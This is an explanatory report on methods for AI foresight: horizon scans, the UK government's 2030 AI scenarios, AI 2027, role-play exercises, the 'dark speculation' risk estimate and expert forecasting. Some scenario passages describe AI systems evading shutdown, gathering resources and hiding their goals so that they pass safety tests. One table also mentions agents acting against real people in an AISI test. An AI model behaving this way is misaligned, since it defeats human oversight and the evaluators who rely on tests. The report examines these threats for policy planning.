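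The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight practitioners. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 60% of those used it for horizon scanning. They valued it mainly for saving time, but found it poor at spotting unfamiliar or unlikely developments because it drew on existing knowledge. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this finding about the tools of 2025 may not hold for later ones.

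There is little direct evidence on whether AI can propose good issues. The organisers of the 2026 conservation scan found that two submissions were AI-written, and neither reached the final 15. But two is a very small sample, and the panel had given both extra scrutiny.

AI may be more useful for challenging an expert panel. In 2023 a Brazilian project asked experts what kind of organism would cause a future pandemic, and they overwhelmingly chose a virus. When the researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot how such a panel would vote, it predicted that a substantial minority would choose bacteria. Copilot's invented votes are not evidence about pandemics, but they gave the real experts a reason to check whether they had dismissed bacteria too quickly.

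A team scanning for AI risks could also be entering its best signals, which may be confidential, into a tool made by one of the companies it is watching.

### National strategies and working programmes

Many governments say they do horizon scanning. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, found it in 65% of the national AI strategies they examined. They list 20 countries, so 65% would be 13 countries, but elsewhere they give the sample as 15 to 20. More than 60 countries had published national AI strategies by 2025.

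The figure is weak evidence of how many governments have a scanning programme. The researchers also counted strategies that used scanning without naming it. Every strategy on their list dates from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT was released. A government can also publish a strategy without hiring anyone to carry it out.

A working programme has staff, a list of sources, a timetable, an archive of past judgments and an official who has to respond, and it leaves a record of its work. Between June and October 2023, for example, South Korea's disease control agency screened nearly 100,000 media articles and detected 425 events, according to the newsletter of EIOS, the WHO-led system that the agency used. The United Arab Emirates has a national platform for strategic intelligence, though it is not specifically for AI. The World Economic Forum's *How strategic foresight-driven policy can make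 economies more competitive* (2025) describes the platform as part of everyday government, but the Forum helped to build it, and such a description is weaker evidence than a count of signals screened and followed up.

### Do scans only return what experts already believed?

Some horizon scans are an expensive way to find out what experts already thought. In *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026), Zable and Verhulst report on two workshops with 19 senior practitioners. They kept only the developments that came up in both workshops and from several kinds of institution. This filters out personal preoccupations, but also any development that only one person was in a position to notice. The seven results include strain on open data and the fragmentation of rules between countries, which probably surprised few specialists. Zable and Verhulst warn that experts defer to high-status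 colleagues and converge on current concerns.

The choice of experts probably matters too. The 2017 bioengineering panel came from Britain and the United States, the 2020 panel from 13 countries, and their lists differed substantially. Reviewers of *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* asked whether the selection of experts had caused the change. Kemp and colleagues think the more diverse panel contributed, along with better methods, a broader definition of the field and new research. Comparing two scans made three years apart can't show how much each of these contributed. A government could learn more about the effect of panel selection by giving two panels the same brief in the same month and comparing their lists.

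Good scans have safeguards against this. In *Emerging threats and opportunities to managed bee species in European agricultural systems*, experts could give the top score only to issues that were both poorly known and likely to matter. The conservation scan removes most issues that a majority of the panel already knows. At least 5 of its latest 15 issues, including the drone cables and the weight-loss drugs, came from people outside the panel. Panels can therefore learn things that most of their members did not know, if somebody in their network knows them.

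Because horizon scans select for novelty, a ministry that treated a scan's results as its full list of priorities would leave out the best-known dangers. A scan would probably exclude AI-assisted biological weapons, for example, because officials have discussed them for years.

Median ranks also put a lone expert at a disadvantage. Suppose five people rank an issue 1st, 20th, 22nd, 25th and 30th out of 35. The median is 22nd, and it would still be 22nd if the first person had ranked the issue 19th. The conservation team helps to address this by letting participants argue for an issue that scored badly in the first round. In AI, one person inside a company may see a problem well before anyone else, so a scanning team should also report the issues on which its experts disagreed most.

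## Scenarios and estimates of harms that have never happened

Officials may learn from a horizon scan that AI agents could one day attack hospitals without human help. The scan won't show whether the officials' plans would cope, but scenarios can be used to test them. Some researchers also want to estimate how often such a disaster would happen and what it would cost.

### How Britain built its scenarios for 2030

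The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) quickly wrote its first set of AI scenarios for the 2023 Bletchley summit. According to *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team consulted more than 70 experts and began with 27 important and highly uncertain factors. It grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. Capability, for example, ranged from systems that only respond to requests to an early form of artificial general intelligence that sets its own goals.

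Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which is too many to write up. The team therefore compared each outcome with every outcome of the other uncertainties and removed any combination containing two that did not make sense together. For example, if the experts decided that open access to the best models can't coexist with close global cooperation, the eight combinations containing both would be removed. In the real exercise, 13 combinations remained. Experts voted on these to help the team choose five that were varied and interesting, and the team then wrote a full narrative for each.

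The weak point is judging which developments can't occur together, because a surprising future may look incoherent beforehand. For instance, the scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used. GO-Science accepts in its 2026 update that this could be wrong, since laws, culture or limited access might keep use low.

The narratives leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. The 2023 team also deliberately left out futures that go mostly well, because most of its experts thought good outcomes would require government action. But officials who test a restriction only against troubled futures will see the harm it prevents more easily than the benefits it blocks.

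### The 2026 update

In June 2026 GO-Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, written with AISI and Britain's technology ministry. It has six critical uncertainties, because the team separated the loss of jobs from the spread of AI. It also replaced the paired extremes with scores from 1 to 5, which allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Four of the five published scenarios rework themes from 2023.

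| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the narratives and in places differ by about a point from the accompanying charts. The scale is relative, so even a 1 for capability means systems much more capable than those of mid-2026, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use.

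In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028 and a fall in the AI market weakens the economy for a while. Defenders mostly keep up with attackers, and the jobs lost are mainly junior. *Open Frontier* has the same level of capability, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have nearly caught up with closed ones. Attackers gain more from this than defenders do. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown.

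In *Augmented Growth*, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. Dangerous incidents have led allied countries to agree on safety standards. AI is equally capable in *Transformation Economy*, but two American companies supply the leading systems, firms automate many jobs outright, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. Much of the profit leaves Britain.

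*Take-Off* is the most extreme scenario. From 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, partly because AI has automated AI research. The most advanced system has developed hidden goals during training. Its operators, in an arms race, dismiss the warning signs and let it run critical systems.

The set is most useful where two scenarios share a capability score. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3, yet one is a boom with stable employment and the other has recession-level unemployment. A ministry that tracked only AI capabilities could not tell which of the two its country was heading for.

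### One policy in two futures

GO-Science recommends *stress-testing*, in which officials check a policy against each scenario and note where it fails. For example, they could check a hypothetical rule requiring AISI to test every frontier model before a company could offer it in Britain.

In Open Frontier, the policy fails because the government can't enforce it. Many companies in several countries release powerful models, and Western rules have little effect on the leading Chinese ones. Users can download models from abroad and remove safeguards from models that AISI has passed. The government could still learn from testing what attackers could do, so AISI might test models after release and send its findings to hospitals and power companies.

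In Take-Off, the only developer that matters is a partnership between the US government and American companies. It gives Britain limited access to its model several months after the US government gets it. When AISI runs its tests, the model hides its goals well enough to pass. A pass would then be worse than no test, because ministers might rely on it when they decide whether to connect the model to the electricity grid. The British government would do better to negotiate earlier access, pay for research on detecting deception, and make sure operators could run the grid without AI.

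Stronger defences for essential services help in both futures, but the testing rule needs a different fix in each. Officials can also look for measurements that would show which future is approaching. For Open Frontier, one obvious measure is the delay before an open-weight model matches a closed one, which GO-Science put at about three months.

The Department of Health and Social Care has tried a fuller version. It assumed high capability, kept the three scenarios with that assumption, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about what each would mean for the health system. Narrowing the scenarios made the exercise manageable but excluded Slow Burn, in which the AI market falls, many start-ups collapse and investment dries up. A hospital that depends on a small AI supplier might want to plan for that. The published case study explains the department's method but doesn't name a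 policy that changed as a result.

### The 2023 set against events

The first set is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. By then, some of its "key turning points in 2025" should already have been happening. The comparison below extends to late 2026.

| In the 2023 set | What happened |
|---|---|
| Authoritarian states begin to sell cheap, capable AI worldwide in 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost system in January 2025, and China came to lead in open-weight models |
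| Shortages of chips or data centres in 2025 steer developers towards smaller or narrower systems | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and general-purpose systems kept improving |
| Open-source developers create highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s | Capable agents arrived earlier, and companies with closed models led |
| Agents cause damage while pursuing a goal | Agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations |
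| AI-based attacks on infrastructure and public services multiply | NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, with people still directing them |
| If AI disappoints, large laboratories are only just moving beyond advanced generative AI in 2030 | By February 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, about half the time |

The 2023 scenarios covered most of the kinds of trouble that followed, but they had agents arriving too late and from the wrong developers. The new scores also show how far expectations had moved. GO-Science gave Open Frontier a 1 for capability because it now represents a slowdown, while the closest 2023 scenario, "AI 'Wild West'", had a 3. The 2023 set had no equivalent of Augmented Growth, in which capable AI mostly helps workers.

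Matches like these are weak evidence of foresight. Five broad scenarios contain so many claims that some are bound to fit, and a reader looking back will notice the ones that do. The scenarios had no probabilities attached, so nobody can score their accuracy. A better test would be whether they led any department to prepare for cheap Chinese models or autonomous agents. GO-Science reports that departments used the 2023 scenarios widely, but that doesn't show whether they decided anything differently.

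### One story told in detail

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a single detailed story. They began with the period up to mid-2025, wrote what they thought would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. After finishing one ending, they added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point.

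The stated goal of *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, so it is partly a forecast. The title causes some confusion because 2027 was the forecast's single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but its median dates were somewhat later. The median can fall after the most likely year because a long tail of later years may hold more total probability than the years up to that point.

The detail is useful because people can check it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace in the story. At that rate, a year of real progress covers a little under eight months of the plot. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

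Some predictions were much further off than the average suggests. In the story, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, including one that AI "personal assistants" would appear in 2025 but struggle to find many users.

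The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions before averaging. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean rose to 75% and the median to 84%. They were grading their own work, but they published the full list of predictions and outcomes. The comparison had shifted again by November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the story had predicted for five months later.

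A ministry that relies on a single scenario may plan for only one future. GO-Science's set of scenarios protects against that, but its narratives are too broad to show that an assumption has failed by a particular month. Officials could use the set to test a policy, and a single detailed scenario to decide which events to watch for.

### Role-play

In a written scenario the author decides how everyone reacts, whereas participants in a role-play exercise have to decide for themselves, often with poor information and other players working against them. RAND's "Day After AGI" series applies this format to the arrival of artificial general intelligence.

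Role-play can also explore what an attacker might do. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played hostile groups and planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their ability to develop a viable weapon. That finding applies to the models of the time. Carpenter and colleagues also ask whether the same teams might later have chosen something deadlier, or found other ways to use the models for harm.

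This kind of exercise is good at exposing gaps, such as two departments that each expect the other to disconnect a failing system. But a few groups playing for a few afternoons can only show that a mistake is possible, not how often real officials would make it.

### Dark speculation

To compare an imagined disaster with other calls on public money, a government needs to know roughly how likely it is and how much it would cost. Carpenter and colleagues propose a method for estimating both, called *dark speculation*. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophe, then a separate team of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates the likelihood and cost of each.

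Terrorism insurance offers a precedent for estimating harms that have never happened. In a "data call", a US government programme describes an imaginary attack to insurers and asks what they would lose. In one data call, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers have to estimate the damage to property, the lost business and the medical claims of workers in the area, although no such attack has ever happened.

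Because the scenario specifies a street corner and a wind direction, an insurer can look up which buildings and employers it covers inside the zone, which it couldn't do for "a major radiological attack". But the data call mainly collects estimates of losses, not of the chance of an attack. It therefore shows that insurers can estimate the cost of something that has never happened, but not whether they can judge how likely it is.

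Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into three groups. *Observed* events have happened, and *imagined* events have been written down but have not happened. *Unimagined* events are the source of radical uncertainty, and the paper labels them *solus Deus scit*, "God alone knows". Writing a story moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, and if the event then occurs it becomes observed. The process runs in rounds:

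1. The writers produce a story with actors, a sequence of steps and enough context to estimate the damage.
2. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period, and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile they update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency in charge combines all the estimates and publishes them with the story.
5. The writers begin another story.

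In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist gets help from an AI system to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway, exposing 5,000 people. Writing out the steps shows where somebody could intervene. The AI company might notice the requests, or the security services might check laboratories for missing materials. These ideas for prevention could be useful even if the underwriters' figures are poor.

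### The arithmetic of an imagined loss

The calculation starts from a standard insurance formula:

*X*(*t*) = Σ *Z*ᵢ, summed from *i* = 1 to *N*(*t*)

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes in a period of length *t*, *Z*ᵢ is the loss from the *i*th one, and *X*(*t*) is the total loss. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and the average loss from each is ξ. The expected total loss is λ × ξ × *t*.

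If an AI agent shut down a regional power grid once in 100 years on average, at a cost of £6 billion each time, the expected loss would be £60 million a year, or £600 million over a decade. But the chance of at least one shutdown in a decade would be only 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or about 10%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

An analyst can find the rate of observed events by dividing the number of cases by the years of records, but this method gives a rate of zero for anything that has never happened. For imagined events, Carpenter and colleagues therefore use the underwriters' estimates. They add the observed and imagined losses and call the result the *process-knowable risk estimate*. The invented figures below illustrate the calculation.

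| Event | Group | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer failure across a group of hospitals | Observed | 0.5 | £40 million | £20 million |
| Shutdown of a regional grid | Imagined | 0.01 | £6 billion | £60 million |
| Nerve-agent attack | Imagined | 0.002 | £10 billion | £20 million |
| Total | | | | £100 million |

An analyst who used only past events would report £20 million. Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who has no formal process but thinks of each imagined event with probability π. If π is 0.25, that analyst will on average count £20 million of the £80 million in imagined losses and report a total of £40 million. The shortfall is (1 − π) × λ × ξ summed over the imagined events, or £60 million here.

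The shortfall is measured against the estimate from dark speculation, not against the true risk, so this result is less impressive than it looks. The paper allows for errors in the underwriters' loss figures but assumes that they average out to zero. If the underwriters had estimated that the grid would shut down once in 10 years, the total would have been £640 million. At once in 1,000 years, it would have been £46 million. It might take decades to learn which estimate was closest. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who have speculated a lot may become overconfident about the events they haven't imagined, which the total leaves out.

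They also work out when to stop. Another round is worthwhile as long as the better estimates and new ideas for prevention are worth more than the cost of writing and underwriting. The gains probably shrink over time, because people outside the process also get better at imagining what could go wrong.

### Why the two teams must be independent

A writer who has spent weeks making a disaster scenario believable is badly placed to judge it very unlikely. Underwriters who did not help write it can consider how many things would have to go wrong and assign it a low frequency.

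Carpenter and colleagues consider a *red line event*, one with an expected loss so high that a regulator would delay or ban an AI system. Suppose the writers produce a terrifying story about an event that is almost impossible. If the underwriters recognize how unlikely it is, their estimate of the expected loss falls and the regulator doesn't act on the story. If they share the writers' alarm, the process does harm, and an analyst who had never heard the story might have given better advice. The danger is greatest in early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one.

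The two teams may not judge independently even if they work in separate offices, because they may read the same articles and talk to the same AI companies. An insurer that hopes to sell cover against AI disasters also has some incentive to give high estimates. An agency could send each story to several groups of underwriters and compare their answers before the groups meet.

The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Its model treats catastrophes as independent, but one new way to break into computers may lead to several attacks in a row, and a power failure can disrupt transport and banking. Attackers could also learn from published stories. A misaligned AI system might even choose a form of harm that nobody had written about, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the speculation private. That would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates. The case for dark speculation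 is only mathematical so far, and the method needs a trial with real underwriters.

### Do vivid stories mislead?

Adding details to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. "An AI agent shuts down a power grid" is at least as likely as "an AI agent shuts down a power grid in February, using a contractor's stolen password". People often judge the longer version to be more likely, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. If a scenario has 20 independent details and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 12%.

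Whether a story stands for one exact event or a whole class of events matters a great deal for underwriting, but little for stress-testing, since a plan that copes with a February attack will probably cope with one in March. If the underwriters estimate the risk of only the exact story, their figure will be far too low to stand for attacks on power grids in general. If they estimate the risk of all such attacks, and the writers have produced ten stories about grids, adding up the ten estimates would count the same risk ten times. Carpenter and colleagues note that events must be distinct before anyone can add them together. The agency should therefore tell the underwriters which class of event each story represents.

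Vividness may also bias readers towards bad outcomes. In research GO-Science commissioned on public views of its 2023 scenarios, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. The exercise was small and quick, but officials may well react the same way. They can guard against this by writing down a probability before they read the full narrative and explaining any change afterwards. A story can justify a higher estimate by revealing a new route to disaster, but not merely by being frightening.

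### Setting priorities without probabilities

The British scenarios, by contrast, include no estimates of likelihood, because GO-Science put these outside the scope of its work. A minister who can fund only one programme therefore can't tell from them whether to prepare for the mass unemployment in Transformation Economy or the uncontrollable systems in Take-Off.

Readers may also assign probabilities to scenarios without noticing. Five scenarios side by side seem to have a 20% chance each. Take-Off combines themes from two of the 2023 scenarios. If the team had kept those two separate and published six scenarios, the same reader would have given the pair a combined chance of one third instead of 20%, though nothing about the world had changed.

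Many decisions don't need a probability, because some measures help in every scenario. In 2023 GO-Science called these "low regret" and gave training in the safe use of AI as an example. They still cost money, so a government can't adopt all of them, but it can compare them without knowing how fast AI will advance.

Other measures pay off in only one scenario, and an official can calculate how likely that scenario must be for a measure to break even. Suppose a programme costs £20 million and would prevent £400 million of damage in Take-Off but do nothing in the other scenarios. Ignoring any difference in timing, it is worth funding if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. The official only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure. If well-informed people disagree even about that, the official needs a forecast rather than more scenarios.

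## Expert and crowd forecasts, and how accurate they have been

The £20 million programme against Take-Off was worth funding only if the chance of that scenario was above 5%, so the funding decision depends on estimating that chance. There are four common ways to collect such estimates. In a *survey*, researchers question many people once. In a *panel*, they question the same people repeatedly, which shows how those people change their minds. In a *tournament*, participants compete to be accurate, sometimes for money. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays £1 sells for 30p, the traders as a group put the chance at roughly 30%.

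Organisers often recruit *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. That record comes mostly from political questions settled within two years.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

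In 2022, participants in a forecasting tournament estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Forecaster | Probability | Score, given that AI reached gold | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.007 |
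| Anyone answering 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The experts did better, but both groups came close to the worst possible score. The 2.3% forecast may still have been reasonable, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43.

The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². They can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when they report what they believe.

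The score is much less useful for rare disasters. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 overstates the risk a hundredfold, but the expected penalty is less than 0.0001, so small that no realistic number of questions would expose the mistake.

Forecasters also check *calibration*, or whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A study of about one million resolved questions on four platforms found good calibration overall in 12 subject areas, but systematic bias in some highly consequential ones, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

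### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Another post by the organisers, *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, reverses the two numbers. Williams is almost certainly right, since 89 superforecasters completed the pre-tournament survey.

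Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, argued, revised their numbers, and compiled the best arguments for high and low estimates. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

The two groups disagreed widely about the long run. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The study defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The gap was widest for AI, where experts put the chance of extinction at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%.

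Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because their forecasts for 2100 would not be checked soon enough to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits that explanation. The format may not have helped. One participant, commenting on the announcement, recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback from mostly anonymous teammates.

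The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
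| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters' error was closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

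The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did, and they expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was.

Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. The rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, a ministry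 that pays for forecasts should first extend the existing trend, which costs almost nothing, and ask forecasters to explain any departure from it.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on any long-run risk. The experts' better results on AI so far therefore can't settle whether their 3% estimate of extinction risk or the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearer the truth. The experts also weren't a representative sample of their fields. The organisers recruited some of them through groups that work on existential risk, and only 7 of the 14 specialists in biological risk completed the final survey, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters.

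### A panel asked every month

In June 2025 the Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey planned to last three years. Its panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants give ranges as well as single figures, and explain their reasoning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A minister who relied on one trusted adviser would therefore still face a wide range of possible outcomes.

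In reporting one early result, the Institute said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The panellists had actually predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario, at the end of 2030, as the closest match to reality. Readers pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that exactly 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, and so would one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will. Only the second expert thinks the rapid scenario could win a majority. The Institute corrected its wording in November 2025.

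The panel's forecasts of AI performance have tended to be too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The model solved only 5 of 15 problems, so the jump looks more dramatic than it was, but the model still reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

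The spring 2026 survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. Panellists forecast the longest *time horizon* that any model would reach by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with 80% success. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The model had therefore passed the public's year-end forecast and come within 18 minutes of the experts' before the survey closed.

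Surveying the same people repeatedly shows how their views change. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, with superforecasters raising theirs by about twice as much. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. For example, they expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030.

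The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median probability of that agreement was 80%. Half of 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not is several years later.

The clearest surprise has been in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a prize of $1 million. In November 2026 one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, a 60% chance is about 6% a year, and the proof came within about a year and a half. Yet the forecast's Brier score is a respectable 0.16, and it would have been the same if the proof had come in December 2040.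 This kind of timing error shows up when forecasters give probabilities for several dates instead of one.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts had also been too cautious. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. A government that responded by moving every AI forecast earlier would be assuming that the next 18 months will surprise people in the same direction as the last.

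### How wording changes the answer

Surveys of AI researchers include more people than any panel, but small changes in a question can move the answers by decades. In a large 2023 survey reviewed by Sarma and colleagues, the median respondent gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and of the "full automation of labor" by 2116. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so the dates ought to be close. Slow adoption might explain some of the 69-year gap, if respondents took the second question to include adoption.

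Both dates had moved sharply since a survey a year earlier, which put the first at 2060 and the second at 2164. A ministry that had planned around either earlier date would have had to revise its plans within a year.

The review itself shows how easily definitions can change. Its summary describes the 2047 milestone as outperforming humans at every task, but a later chapter describes it as performing most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much easier standard to meet. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text under the direction of RAND's researchers, who checked and revised it. The researchers caught misattributed quotations and references to nonexistent papers, but they seem to have missed this inconsistency.

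The format in which people answer can also affect their forecasts. In a public survey linked to the 2022 tournament, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A member of the Institute's staff, replying to a reader, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. Experts and superforecasters are probably less affected by the format, but nobody in that exchange knew by how much.

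Skilled forecasters can also give answers that seem inconsistent. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters in the tournament gave a 3.75% chance that AI would transform the economy by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. They also forecast the price of computing power, spending on it, and improvements in AI methods. When the organisers put those forecasts into a well-known model of AI progress, it implied a chance of about 35%. The superforecasters may have rejected the model. But an official who saw only one of these figures would form a very different impression of their beliefs from an official who saw only the other.

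### Markets and machine forecasters

Prediction markets and forecasting websites react to news faster than surveys. On Metaculus, a site that scores its users' forecasts, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues warn that such sites need a definition of AGI that anybody can check, which usually means an easier target and therefore an earlier date. This may explain some of the gap between the Metaculus date and the LEAP experts' forecast of 2050.

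Real-money markets have another problem with distant events, because traders have to lock up their money. Suppose a contract pays £1 at the end of 2040 if some event has happened by then. A trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay only about 50p for it today, even if certain of winning. Unless the market pays interest, a price of 50p could therefore mean anything from an even chance to near certainty. Because few people trade such contracts, it is also cheap for somebody with a stake in AI to move the price.

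AI systems now make forecasts too. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on the Institute's test in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 the Institute judged that AI had probably caught up with skilled humans, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. In spring 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points.

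AI forecasting could make continuous foresight much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A ministry could put the same hundred questions to an AI system every morning. But AI systems have shown their skill on ordinary questions that could be answered soon, and matching superforecasters on such questions does not mean that they would have foreseen the events that superforecasters missed.

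### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, regularly revises its forecasts. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

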